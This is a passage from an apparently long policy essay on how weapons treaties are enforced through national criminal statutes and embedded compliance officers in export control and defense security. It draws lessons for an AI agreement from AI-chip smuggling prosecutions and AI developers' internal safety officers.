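California's SB 53 and the federal false-statement law apply directly to companies or people, but a treaty normally binds only the countries that join it. A chemist in Ohio who secretly makes nerve gas has therefore not violated the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States has to make her act a crime under its own law before anyone can put her on trial. If governments agreed to limit AI, they would likewise have to make false attestations a crime under their own laws before an executive could go to prison for one.

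### From treaty to statute

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires each state to forbid people and companies on its territory to do anything that the Convention forbids states to do. Under Article VII, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces, this must include "enacting penal legislation with respect to such activity". The state must also extend its criminal law to acts "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality". A Belgian chemist who helps another country make sarin can therefore face trial in Belgium, even if the government she worked for approved.

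The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is much vaguer than the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its Article IV, quoted in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention*, requires each state to "take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the development, production and possession of such weapons within its territory or under its control. The article doesn't mention criminal law or nationals abroad, so each state decides which measures are necessary.

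Two of the governments most involved in the treaty took a long time to pass some of the laws that apply it to individuals. The United States joined in 1975, but Congress did not make producing biological weapons a specific crime until 1990. Britain passed its law in 1974, but the law did not cover Britons who made biological weapons abroad until Parliament amended it in December 2001.

### What the statutes punish

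| Statute | Offense | Mental element | Maximum sentence | Are officials exempt? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 U.S.C. 229 and 229A (chemical) | Developing, making, acquiring, keeping, transferring, using or threatening to use a chemical weapon, or helping someone to do so | Knowledge | Any term of years, or life or death if the violation kills someone | Only for holding or transferring weapons that await destruction |
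| 18 U.S.C. 175 (biological) | Developing, making, acquiring, keeping or transferring an agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon, or helping a foreign state to do so | Knowledge | Life | No |
| UK Chemical Weapons Act 1996 | Using, developing, making, possessing or transferring a chemical weapon, or making military preparations to use one | Depends on the purpose the person intended, with a defense for some people who had no reason to suspect | Life | No, although the Crown itself cannot be criminally liable |
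| UK Biological Weapons Act 1974 | Developing, making, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping agents that have no peaceful justification, or weapons to deliver them | None stated for most acts; for transfers, knowledge or reason to believe that the use will not be peaceful | Life | No |

The exemption in United States Code's *Chapter 11B—Chemical Weapons* exists because the United States still had a large stockpile when Congress passed the law in 1998. Somebody had to guard the weapons and move them to the incinerators. The exemption covers keeping, owning, transferring and receiving weapons, but not developing, making or using them. The United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in July 2023, so the exemption now has little left to cover. On a plain reading, an Army chemist who made new nerve gas for use in war would commit a crime even if a general had ordered it. (The definitions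 in the United States Code also count foreign governments and US states as "persons" who can violate the law. They do not mention the federal government.)

The United States Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (Section 175) has no exemption for officials. Officials can still do defensive research, such as growing anthrax to test a vaccine, because the crime depends on the purpose. A lesser offense, punishable by up to 10 years in prison, covers knowingly possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. Prosecutors can use it when they can prove what someone possessed but not what they planned to do with it.

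Under the UK's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, a person accused of using, possessing or transferring a chemical weapon has a defense if she proves that she neither knew nor suspected what it was, and had no reason to suspect. She also has a defense if she did suspect, but took all reasonable steps to tell the government or the police as soon as she reasonably could. For example, a warehouse manager who suspects that drums in her care contain mustard gas can protect herself by reporting them at once. People who develop or make the weapons cannot use either defense.

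The older British statute, the *Biological Weapons Act 1974*, is harsher on executives. When a company commits the offense, a director or manager is also guilty if she connived at it or if it was attributable to her negligence. She faces the same punishment as any other offender, so in theory a negligent director could get life in prison. By comparison, John Park, the supermarket president, paid $250 in total for failing to prevent his company's violation. A British court seems unlikely to impose a life sentence for negligence, and the Act would be more credible if it set a lower maximum for it.

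Neither British law exempts soldiers or civil servants. As passed, the 1974 Act barred courts-martial from trying offences under it, which only makes sense if Parliament thought some defendants might be soldiers. But in England and Wales, a prosecution under the Act needs the consent of the Attorney General, who is a member of the government. If a minister secretly ordered a weapons program, a colleague would therefore decide whether the prosecution could go ahead.

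### How a declaration gets from a factory to The Hague

The Chemical Weapons Convention also requires states to declare what their chemical industry makes, because many ordinary chemicals can become weapons. Thiodiglycol, for example, goes into ballpoint ink and dyes, but a weapons maker can turn it into mustard gas. Suppose a plant in Texas makes 40 tonnes of it in 2026:

1. The plant's staff add up the year's production. The Convention sets the threshold for this chemical at one tonne a year, so the plant has to declare it.
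2. The plant's owner, operator or a senior manager is responsible for the declaration, which includes a signed certification form. It goes to the Commerce Department by the end of February 2027.
3. Commerce officials check it for gaps and errors, and combine it with declarations from other plants.
4. The State Department, which is the US national authority, sends the national declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague by the end of March.
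5. The OPCW compares what countries say they exported with what their customers say they imported. It can also send inspectors to the plant, because the plant makes more than 10 tonnes a year.

The value of the third step depends on the national authority. The notes to an Indian bill, on the legal database Indian Kanoon, made the authority responsible for checking that declarations are accurate, consistent and complete. An authority that only forwarded declarations would not catch false ones.

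Now suppose that the plant really made 60 tonnes. What this costs the manager who signed for 40 depends on what she knew and did:

| What the manager did | Law that applies | Maximum prison term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She relied on a meter that nobody knew was faulty | None | None |
| She willfully sent no declaration at all | The act that carries out the Convention in the US | 1 year |
| She knew the true figure and signed for 40 tonnes | The federal false-statement law | 5 years |
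| She also helped get the missing 20 tonnes to a buyer who she knew would make mustard gas | 18 U.S.C. 229 | Any term of years, or life or death if the violation kills someone |

The five-year penalty applies because the manager sends her form to a US department rather than directly to The Hague. Penalties vary by country. In Britain, the 1996 Act sets a maximum of two years for knowingly giving a false answer to an official notice about a suspected weapon.

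The OPCW cannot punish the manager. The declaration it receives is a statement by the United States, and the Convention requires the state to give the site's name, location and owner, but not the name of the person who signed for the site. If the figures don't match, the OPCW asks the US government about the mismatch, and the government decides whether to investigate the manager. This works well when the government also wants to find out what happened to the 20 tonnes.

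The Biological Weapons Convention has nothing comparable. It has no inspectors, and no treaty body relies on declarations signed by laboratory directors. Member states exchange information every year, but the treaty does not require them to. In August 2026 a working group was still revising a draft report on how to strengthen the treaty, and a headline listed in CBW Events' *Documents published in August 2026* mentions disagreements over verification.

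### How many states have passed the laws

Progress was slow at first. In 1998, the OPCW reviewed the laws that member states had sent it and found only 26 that seemed comprehensive enough to carry out the Convention. Only 18 extended criminal penalties to nationals abroad.

The latest count, in OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), describes the position on July 31, 2025:

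| | 2013 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States with some implementing law | 142 | 166 |
| States whose law covers all the basic measures | 107 | 130 |
| States that fully extend criminal law to nationals abroad | 122 | 132 |

Twenty-eight years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, 63 of its 193 member states still lack a complete set of basic laws. These laws include the prohibitions, penalties for violating them and controls on the trade in listed chemicals. Of the 63 states, 27 have reported no law at all, and only nine of those answered the OPCW's latest request for information. Every member except Somalia has named a national authority, which is much easier than passing a criminal law.

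The true position may be worse, because states report on themselves. Some told the OPCW that they lack a complete picture of their own laws on the subject, and some reported less complete laws than they had reported the year before. The count also doesn't show whether anybody enforces the laws.

Updating national laws is slow as well. In 2019, after the poisoning of a former Russian spy in England, member states added Novichok nerve agents to the most tightly controlled list. The change took effect in June 2020. Five years later, only 82 states had confirmed that it applied under their own law. Most laws forbid any toxic chemical that someone intends as a weapon, so making Novichok to poison people is a crime in many of the other countries too. The gap mainly affects licensing and reporting. An AI agreement with a compute limit that falls over time could face the same delay, unless national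 laws refer to whatever the current limit is.

In April 2004, two months after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad, the UN Security Council tried to fill the gaps with Resolution 1540. The resolution requires every UN member to adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing, transferring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also forbid helping or financing such acts, and must control sensitive materials and exports. These duties apply even to the states outside the Chemical Weapons Convention (Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan). The Biological Weapons Convention had left vague whether states must pass laws against biological weapons, and the resolution makes this an explicit requirement.

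Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or organization "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". The definition covers a smuggler, but a scientist in an official weapons program can argue that it does not cover her. The Security Council was worried about terrorists and people like Khan, and its permanent members were unlikely to vote for a resolution that exposed their own officials.

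### Whom prosecutors have charged

The best-known case under the US chemical weapons law arose from a personal dispute. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, discovered that her friend Myrlinda Haynes was pregnant by Bond's husband. Bond stole an arsenic-based chemical from her employer, ordered another chemical online, and spread them on Haynes's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times. Haynes usually noticed the chemicals and suffered only a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under section 229, and she received six years in prison.

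In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the US Department of Justice argued that the law broadly forbids the knowing use of a chemical weapon, and that poisoning a rival is not a peaceful purpose. The Supreme Court justices ruled unanimously for Bond, but for different reasons. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the law would cover an ordinary local assault, normally a matter for the states, only if Congress had clearly said so. Justice Antonin Scalia thought the law plainly covered Bond's conduct, but that this part of it was unconstitutional. The majority did not decide how far a treaty can expand the powers of Congress.

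Scalia's reading of the text seems better, because the definition covers any toxic chemical unless the person intends a permitted use. The drafters took this broad definition from the Convention, where it stops states from evading the ban by inventing new poisons. In a criminal statute, the same definition covered a jealous neighbor's use of toxic chemicals, and the Court read it more narrowly. Prosecutors should still be able to use section 229 without difficulty in a real weapons case after *Bond*.

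The case of Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, is much closer to what the treaties are for. In the 1980s he sold Iraq more than 1,000 tonnes of thiodiglycol, which Iraq turned into mustard gas and used against Iranians and Iraqi Kurds. He said he had believed the chemical was for the textile industry. In 2005 a court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years. An appeals court raised this to 17, and in 2009 the Dutch Supreme Court cut six months from the sentence because the case had taken so long.

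The appeals court found that van Anraat, who supplied Iraq's poison gas program for years, knew that Iraq would make poison gas from the chemical and use it. The courts did not convict him of complicity in genocide, because prosecutors could not prove he knew that the Iraqi leadership intended to destroy the Kurds as a group.

Van Anraat made his sales before the Convention existed, so Dutch prosecutors relied on an older law against war crimes rather than a chemical weapons law. The war crimes law required proof that someone had used the gas in war. Under a statute like section 229, prosecutors could have charged him as soon as the first shipment left, provided they could prove he knew its purpose.

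Bond and van Anraat were both private individuals, and so are most of the other people convicted over such weapons. Shannon Richardson, for example, an actress who mailed letters containing ricin to President Obama and others, received 18 years in 2014. There are several reasons for this pattern:

- A government that runs a secret weapons program also controls the police and prosecutors who would have to investigate it. The Soviet Union, which ran a vast biological program after signing the treaty, did not put its own scientists on trial.
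- Foreign prosecutors usually need a connection to the crime, such as a suspect or victim of their own nationality. Article VII does not require states to try foreigners for what they did abroad.
- International law protects sitting heads of state from foreign criminal courts. In July 2025, France's highest court annulled an arrest warrant for Bashar al-Assad over a 2013 sarin attack near Damascus, because he had still been Syria's president when French judges issued it. Judges could issue a new one only because he had since lost power.

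In a state program, the government itself makes the false declaration. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, shortly after that attack, and declared a stockpile for destruction. The OPCW (2026) reports further evidence that the Assad government withheld information on the extent of its program. Inspectors and officials of the new government visited eight undeclared locations in November 2025 and January 2026. At one location, a sample from an earlier visit had tested positive for a chemical warfare agent. A Syrian factory manager who had refused to sign a false form would have had nobody in Syria to report it to.

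Officials sometimes face trial after their government falls. An Iraqi court sentenced Ali Hassan al-Majid, a cousin of Saddam Hussein, to death in 2010 for the gas attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja. According to headlines collected by CBW Events, a Syrian court sentenced Assad to death in absentia for war crimes in August 2026. An official who expects the government to last has little reason to fear such a trial.

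### The Harvard Sussex draft convention

In the late 1990s, the Harvard Sussex Program, a research group led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and Julian Perry Robinson of the University of Sussex, worked with international lawyers on a treaty to fill this gap. Their draft would make it an international crime to develop, make, acquire, keep, transfer or use biological or chemical weapons, or to order someone else to do so. It would cover everyone from laboratory staff to heads of state. Acting in an official capacity or on a superior's orders would not be a defense.

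Any member state that found a suspect on its territory would have to try her or extradite her to a state that would, regardless of her nationality or where she had committed the crime. The treaties against aircraft hijacking and torture already work this way. The International Criminal Court would not be a substitute, because it can try people for using poison gas in war but not for secretly building a stockpile.

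In 1999, Britain's highest court relied on the torture treaty when it ruled that Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile, had no immunity from extradition on torture charges. Chile, Spain and Britain had all joined that treaty. The ruling strengthened the case for the Harvard Sussex draft by suggesting that a similar treaty could remove the immunity of former leaders. It probably also alarmed governments that had been thinking about signing one. In 2002 the International Court of Justice limited this idea by ruling that Belgium had violated international law when it issued an arrest warrant for Congo's serving foreign minister.

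The British government suggested negotiating a convention of this kind in a 2002 paper on strengthening the biological weapons treaty, but states never adopted one. The most likely reason is that even governments with no weapons program do not want foreign courts to try their officials, because military laboratories do secret defensive research that a hostile prosecutor could describe as weapons work. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, governments were also more worried about terrorists than about each other's officials, and Resolution 1540 dealt with terrorists without exposing officials to prosecution.

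A more principled objection is that scientists who could face trial in any member state would have a good reason to keep quiet. A regime that wants to give up its weapons needs its scientists to explain what they made and where they put it. The draft could have handled this by protecting people who disclose a program, much as the British statute protects someone who promptly reports a suspected weapon.

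A state with a secret program would probably not join, and its serving leaders would keep their immunity in any case. Scientists and managers in a state that joined and later cheated would have more to lose. Many of them would like to attend conferences, take jobs abroad or send their children to foreign universities, but they could not safely visit any other member state if somebody revealed what they had done.

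## What powers and duties do embedded officers have in export control and defense security?

An American company that wants to export weapons or military technology usually has to apply to the State Department for a license, and an employee called an "empowered official" must sign the application. The official can stop the export by refusing to sign, whereas the manager of a chemical plant signs a declaration of what the plant made last year, when it is too late to stop it. Companies that handle classified information must have a facility security officer, who directs their security measures. The company and its employees with security clearances, including this officer, must also report certain problems to the government.

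### The empowered official

An empowered official must be a direct employee with authority over policy or management, so a company can't rent a signature from a consultant or give the job to a junior clerk. The company has to authorize her in writing, and she has to understand the export laws and the penalties for breaking them. The text of the rule (22 CFR 120.67) on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces trade regulations, also gives her independent authority to:

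- inquire into any aspect of a proposed export
- verify that the transaction is legal and the application accurate
- refuse to sign "without prejudice or other adverse recourse"

The rule dates from 1993, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), though the State Department has since amended and renumbered it. Strictly speaking, it gives the officer the power to verify a transaction but does not require her to use it. She has reason to use it because she vouches for every statement in the application.

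Suppose a company in Ohio makes night-vision goggles, and its sales team has a $1 million order from a foreign distributor for 200 pairs:

1. The sales team drafts the application. It names a city police force as the final user.
2. The empowered official asks for proof, and the distributor sends a letter on police stationery.
3. She calls the police force on its published number. It has 60 officers and has ordered 40 pairs.
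4. She refuses to sign and writes down why. The company can't submit the application without an empowered official's signature, and it can't legally export the goggles without a license.
5. The head of sales is furious, but the company may not punish her for refusing. It can drop the order, or apply to send only the 40 pairs.

A company can have several empowered officials, and the rule does not stop the sales team from taking an application that one official has refused to another. It also does not require anyone to tell the second official or the State Department about the refusal. The exception is that anyone who knows or has reason to know of a proposed arms sale to China, or to another country on the State Department's list of prohibited destinations, must inform the department immediately. An AI agreement could fix this by requiring the company to attach any earlier refusal to the application.

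If the official signs knowing that the 160 pairs are missing, she risks prison. Under the Arms Export Control Act, a person who willfully makes an untrue statement of a material fact in a license application faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Willfully exporting without a license carries the same maximum penalties. The State Department can also impose civil penalties of more than $1.2 million per violation without proving that anyone acted willfully.

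An export control officer's warning can help prosecutors convict someone who ignores it. John Reece Roth, an emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on Air Force research into plasma devices for drones. He let graduate students from China and Iran work with controlled data, and he took project files on a trip to China although the university's export control officer had warned him about the rules. A jury convicted him in 2008, and he received four years in prison. Prosecutors had to prove that he acted willfully, which is hard when a professor says he thought he was doing ordinary research, but much easier when a colleague can testify that she told him otherwise.

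### The AI-chip cases

The Commerce Department controls AI chip exports under separate regulations because the chips are not weapons. Violations carry the same 20-year maximum sentence, but those regulations do not require an empowered official. Compliance staff at a chip or server company can therefore object to a sale without having a legal right to refuse it.

The largest case so far involves Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company that builds AI servers. In March 2026, prosecutors charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, a sales manager in Taiwan, Ruei-Tsang Chang, and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, with conspiring to divert servers to China, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The indictment alleges that from 2024 a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers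 and acted as a front for Chinese customers. Servers worth more than $510 million allegedly went on to China in roughly three weeks of 2025.

As the front company's orders grew, Supermicro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarizes the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly tried to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging a "friendly" auditor and of helping to produce false leases to make it seem that the buyer had enough data-center space for its purchases. For the inspections, the conspirators allegedly filled warehouses with non-working replicas of the servers. Before one government visit, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number labels and stick them on the replicas.

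Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is a fugitive. The export-control conspiracy count carries up to 20 years in prison, and the smuggling and fraud counts carry up to five years each (The Vanguard USA, *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*). Prosecutors did not charge the company, and an investigation led by its independent directors cleared the chief executive (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). The company disciplined staff in sales, technical support and business development, but nobody in compliance, according to Circuit Magazine.

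If the allegations are true, the compliance team was right to be suspicious but lacked the rank to insist. A hold is an internal instruction, so a co-founder who sits on the board can press someone to lift it. He would have found it harder to replace a legally required signature, especially if the compliance officer could go to prison for giving it. Fortune (2026) reported that, after an earlier investigation in 2024, a board committee had recommended that Supermicro appoint a chief compliance officer. Within about a week of the indictment, the company had promoted an employee to acting chief compliance officer. Supermicro says she now reports to the general counsel.

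Prosecutors have brought several smaller cases against individuals:

- In November 2025 they charged four people with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes two of them as American citizens and two as Chinese.
- In March 2026 they charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with trying to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company and send them to China through Thailand, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*.
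- On October 1, 2026, they arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in California, over $300 million of servers that he allegedly sent to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Taiwanese prosecutors had indicted nine people over Nvidia B300 chips the month before, as Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* noted.

One of Lui's orders was for 27 servers with H100 chips, at a total price of about $7.6 million, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*. Servers of this kind usually hold eight chips each, so the order would include 216 chips. Those could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about eight weeks.

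Prosecutors accuse these defendants, mostly sellers and brokers, of avoiding the license system. Lui's papers allegedly named buyers and destinations that did not require a license, so a compliance officer had no application to refuse. An AI agreement would have the same gap if an officer had to approve only the training runs that the company described as large, because a dishonest manager would describe a forbidden run as small. It would be safer to require the officer's approval for any job that uses more than a certain number of chips, whatever the manager says it is for.

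### The facility security officer

American companies need a facility clearance from the government before they can see classified information. The rules are in part 117 of title 32 of the federal regulations, and the government's online edition, the eCFR, sets out three posts that every such company must fill:

- The senior management official runs the site and remains accountable for it, even if she delegates the work. Blank Rome's *NISPOM Creates New Requirements for Senior Management Officials*, by a law firm, explains that this is typically the chief executive or majority owner.
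- The facility security officer directs the security measures from day to day.
- The insider-threat official runs a program to collect and report signs that an employee might leak secrets or do damage.

All three must hold security clearances. The senior management official appoints the other two, and one employee may hold more than one post. Each year, the senior management official also certifies to the government in writing that the company has inspected its own security program, told its other key managers the results and corrected the problems. The system combines an embedded officer with a personal attestation by her boss.

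The reporting duties are much more detailed than anything in the empowered-official rule. The security agency in this table is usually the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, and the eCFR gives these deadlines:

| What the company must report | To whom | How fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual, probable or possible espionage, sabotage or terrorism | The nearest FBI office, with a copy to the security agency | Promptly, and in writing even after a phone call |
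| Loss or suspected compromise of classified information | The security agency | An inquiry immediately, a first report promptly once the inquiry confirms it, and a final report after the investigation |
| A cyber incident on an approved classified system | The Pentagon's security office | Immediately |
| An emergency that leaves the site unable to protect classified material | The security agency | As soon as possible |
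| Adverse information about any employee with a clearance | The security agency | No deadline stated |
| Suspicious contacts, such as a stranger fishing for secrets | The security agency | No deadline stated |
| A change of owner, of key managers or of foreign influence over the company | The security agency | No deadline stated |

Hardly any of these deadlines are set in hours or days, although the security agency can issue more specific guidance. A company that has to report "promptly" could say it was still validating the facts, as OpenAI did after the Medicare breach. New York's RAISE Act avoids this problem by setting a 72-hour deadline, and an AI agreement should probably do the same.

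The ban on reporting "rumor or innuendo" also weakens companies' duty to report adverse information. In August 2013, employees of a defense subcontractor called The Experts learned that a colleague, Aaron Alexis, had told police he was hearing voices. The company withdrew his access to classified work and restored it within days. A Pentagon review later found that managers had not told the government because they had decided their information was rumor and innuendo. In September, Alexis used his valid pass to enter the Washington Navy Yard, where he shot twelve people dead.

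The restriction is reasonable because a false report can end someone's career. But it leaves the company to judge whether its own evidence is strong enough to report, and a report usually causes problems for the company. An AI law could let the officer send a doubtful report marked as unconfirmed, so that the verifier could look for evidence the company does not have.

### When the report is about the boss

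Suppose a facility security officer finds a contract showing that her chief executive has secretly taken $200,000 from a foreign company. He is the senior management official who appointed her. He also holds a clearance, and she must report adverse information about any cleared employee to the security agency. The rule doesn't require his permission, and nobody can dismiss the report as rumor because she has the contract. If she thinks he may have been selling secrets, she must also send the FBI a written report.

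He could respond by ordering her to keep quiet, but the duty to report applies to employees with clearances as well as to the company, so obeying him would put her own clearance at risk. She could also call a government hotline or wait for the agency's next security review, when officials can interview employees in private. He could threaten to sue for defamation, but courts have held since 1967 that a company is not liable for making a report that the rules require. This would probably protect the employee who wrote the report as well.

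His best option is to fire her before she sends anything. The company then has to tell the agency that it has a new security officer and name the previous one. An alert official would call the fired officer, but the rule does not require a call, and the company might describe the change as a routine reorganization.

He could also appoint himself, since one person may hold several posts. This is the most serious flaw in the design, though a small company might combine the posts without bad intentions. The clearance requirement applies equally to companies with "five employees or five thousand", according to *FSO Requirements for a Cleared Contractor*, a guide from the job board ClearedJobs.Net. At a company with five employees, the owner may be the only person with time for security. An AI agreement would cover far fewer companies, most of them large, so it could forbid an executive who signs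 the attestation from serving as the embedded officer.

If the officer's report reaches the authorities, the company has to act on it, because its clearance depends on having a senior management official who is eligible for access to classified information. If the chief executive holds that role and loses his eligibility, the board must replace him in it or risk the company's classified business. A fairly junior employee can therefore force this choice on the board, which very few compliance officers elsewhere could do.

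### The affirming official

The Pentagon has more recently added a third job, for contractors whose computers hold sensitive but unclassified information. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification program lists the protections each contractor needs, and the Pentagon began writing the program into contracts in November 2025. Under 32 CFR 170.22, the senior person responsible for compliance must serve as the "affirming official" and state, after each assessment and every year, that the company "has implemented and will maintain" all the security requirements that apply to it. Subcontractors that handle such information need their own affirming officials.

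The official submits the affirmation online, in a Pentagon database. SPRS's *Affirming Official (AO) for CMMC Tutorial* shows that the button to affirm appears 60 days before the previous affirmation expires. If the affirmation lapses, contracting officers may not award the company a contract that requires one, or extend an existing contract, according to the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024).

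The wording is strict because it has no knowledge qualifier and because "will maintain" is a promise about the future. An executive can make that promise honestly and later find it broken. An attestation for an AI agreement should separate statements of fact from promises, since it is hard to prosecute someone for breaking a promise she meant to keep.

The program makes it easier for a company to admit partial failure. Companies at the middle level start with 110 points and lose one to five for most unmet requirements. A company with at least 88 points can get a conditional status if the gaps are minor, and then has 180 days to close them. The affirming official can therefore truthfully affirm a conditional status instead of having to either lie or lose the contract.

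A false affirmation exposes the company to suits under the False Claims Act, as Coalfire Federal warns contractors in *Increased Risk During Annual Affirmations* (2026). Coalfire sells compliance services, so it has an interest in stressing this risk, but it is right about the law. The Act lets the government recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. It covers recklessness and deliberate ignorance as well as actual knowledge, so an official who affirmed without checking could not use ignorance as a defense. It also lets employees sue on the government's behalf and usually gives them between 15 and 30 percent of the recovery.

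These suits predate the new program. MORSECORP, a defense contractor in Massachusetts, scored itself 104 out of 110 in January 2021. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that its true score was minus 142, but it did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after receiving a government subpoena. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million, of which the whistleblower received $851,000. A reward of that size might persuade an engineer at an AI developer to come forward, but the Act applies only if the government has paid money because of the false statement. An AI law would need its own reward, perhaps a share of the company's fine.

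### What the government can take away

An officer who earns a normal salary has influence over executives mainly because of what the government can do to the company. The State Department may revoke, suspend or amend an arms-export license without prior notice, according to the text on FindLaw. It generally may not give licenses to anyone convicted under the main export-control laws, according to the eCFR. A conviction could put a company that depends on foreign arms sales out of business. An empowered official who refuses to sign can therefore tell her colleagues that she is protecting the business, and they may agree.

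Under the clearance rules, the security agency can invalidate a company's clearance without revoking it. The company then can't bid for new classified contracts, but it may continue its existing work if the government customer agrees. If the agency revokes the clearance, the company has to return or dispose of its classified material. Invalidation is a useful intermediate penalty because a government is more likely to use a penalty that doesn't wreck the company or the government's own projects.

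Even so, the threat is less convincing against companies the government depends on. In 2024, Boeing agreed to pay $51 million to settle 199 alleged violations of the arms-export rules, some of which involved China. RTX, which makes missiles and aircraft engines, agreed that year to pay $200 million to settle 750 alleged violations. The State Department let RTX spend half of its penalty on better compliance and barred neither company from exporting. The United States could hardly have stopped both of them from supplying its allies. A government that relied on one or two AI developers for its own defense would have the same problem.

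Both companies had disclosed all of the violations themselves. The State Department "strongly encourages" voluntary disclosure (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) and can reduce the penalty for a company that does it. The two cases show that large companies sometimes report hundreds of their own violations when they expect better treatment for it. They do not show how many violations other companies leave unreported. RTX's experience may also discourage some of those companies from reporting, because it paid $200 million despite disclosing its violations.

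AI developers do not yet need comparable permission to train a model. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require approval for training runs above 10^22 FLOP. An embedded officer could sign each request, as an empowered official signs a license application, and the authority could stop approving new runs at a company that had misled it. Without such a requirement, an embedded officer would have a duty to object but very little power to make the company act on the objection.

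### Pay, access and fear

All three officers still work for the company they check. No official pay figures exist for facility security officers, and the closest substitute is the job-board guide's median of $80,730 for compliance officers in general. An officer at that level may depend on the chief executive for her next raise while she decides whether to report him. The law can forbid him to punish her for a refusal, but it is hard to prove that the refusal is why she wasn't promoted.

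The empowered official's protection is also weaker than its wording suggests. The phrase "without prejudice or other adverse recourse" appears in a definition that names no penalty for a company that fires her and no court where she can sue. She may have a claim under whistleblower laws, but those generally cover people who report something, and she may only have declined to sign.

Brian Markus, who ran cybersecurity at the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, alleged that the company retaliated against him in this way. According to his lawsuit, he refused in July 2015 to sign documents saying that the company met the government's cybersecurity requirements, and he called its ethics hotline. The company dismissed him that September. He sued under the False Claims Act on the government's behalf, and in 2022 the company settled for $9 million on the second day of the trial, without being found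 liable. Markus received $2.61 million, but it took almost seven years, and few people would refuse to sign if they expected to go through that.

An AI agreement could protect its officers better by letting independent directors decide their pay and dismissal. Facebook's order with the FTC gives independent directors such decisions on the appointment and removal of its compliance officers. The agreement could also require the verifier to interview every departing officer within a week, without the company present. These interviews would cost little, and a chief executive would know that the verifier would speak privately with any officer the company fired.

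Officers may also lack the technical access to check what their colleagues tell them. At Supermicro, auditors allegedly mistook rows of replicas for real servers. An edited usage log could fool an AI compliance officer with a legal background just as easily. The defense rules address this by requiring a separate manager for classified computer systems, who must have clearance for everything on them and enough technical skill for the job. A developer's compliance officer would similarly need a deputy who can query the clusters directly, because otherwise she would see only the logs that the infrastructure team sends her.

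Finally, the fear of prison may keep good people out of these jobs. This effect is hard to measure because companies do not publish who turned them down. The risk should be smallest for empowered officials, who can protect themselves by refusing to sign anything they cannot verify. A facility security officer cannot protect herself by doing nothing, because failing to report is itself a violation.

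The affirming official is probably in the worst position. Section 170.22 gives her no right to refuse, and her company loses its eligibility for contracts if nobody affirms, so each year she will be under heavy pressure to sign for hundreds of computers that other people maintain. If an AI agreement puts its signers in that position, sensible executives will either decline the role or ask for high pay, and those who accept most readily may be the ones who don't intend to check what they sign.

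## Who checks AI developers from the inside today?

No law yet requires AI developers to employ anyone like a facility security officer to oversee how they train their models. Under the FTC's order, Meta has compliance officers who certify to the government, but only about privacy. For everything else, developers have created their own safety jobs and committees, and in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also began letting in outside evaluators.

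### Safety officers and committees

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable, and creates a Responsible Scaling Officer to see that this happens. Under the October 2024 version, the officer approves the training and deployment decisions the policy covers, and receives reports from staff who think the company has broken it. Staff can report anonymously, and complaints about the officer go to members of the board.

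Suppose an engineer discovers that someone skipped a required safety test. She can report it anonymously to the compliance officer, who must promptly notify the board if the lapse created a material risk of catastrophe. But the noncompliance procedure does not require the officer or the board to tell anyone outside the company.

The officer isn't independent of the work he checks either. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, took the post in October 2024, so he reviews decisions about models that his own research helps produce. He also has a weaker rule to rely on since Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The company no longer promises to pause development every time its safeguards fall short.

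Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi complains that the company wrote one document for the law and another "for real". This isn't necessarily dishonest, since lawyers naturally promise less in a document that a state can enforce. But an executive who swore that the company had followed "its framework" might be vouching for the less important document, so an attestation law would have to specify which one the executive is attesting to.

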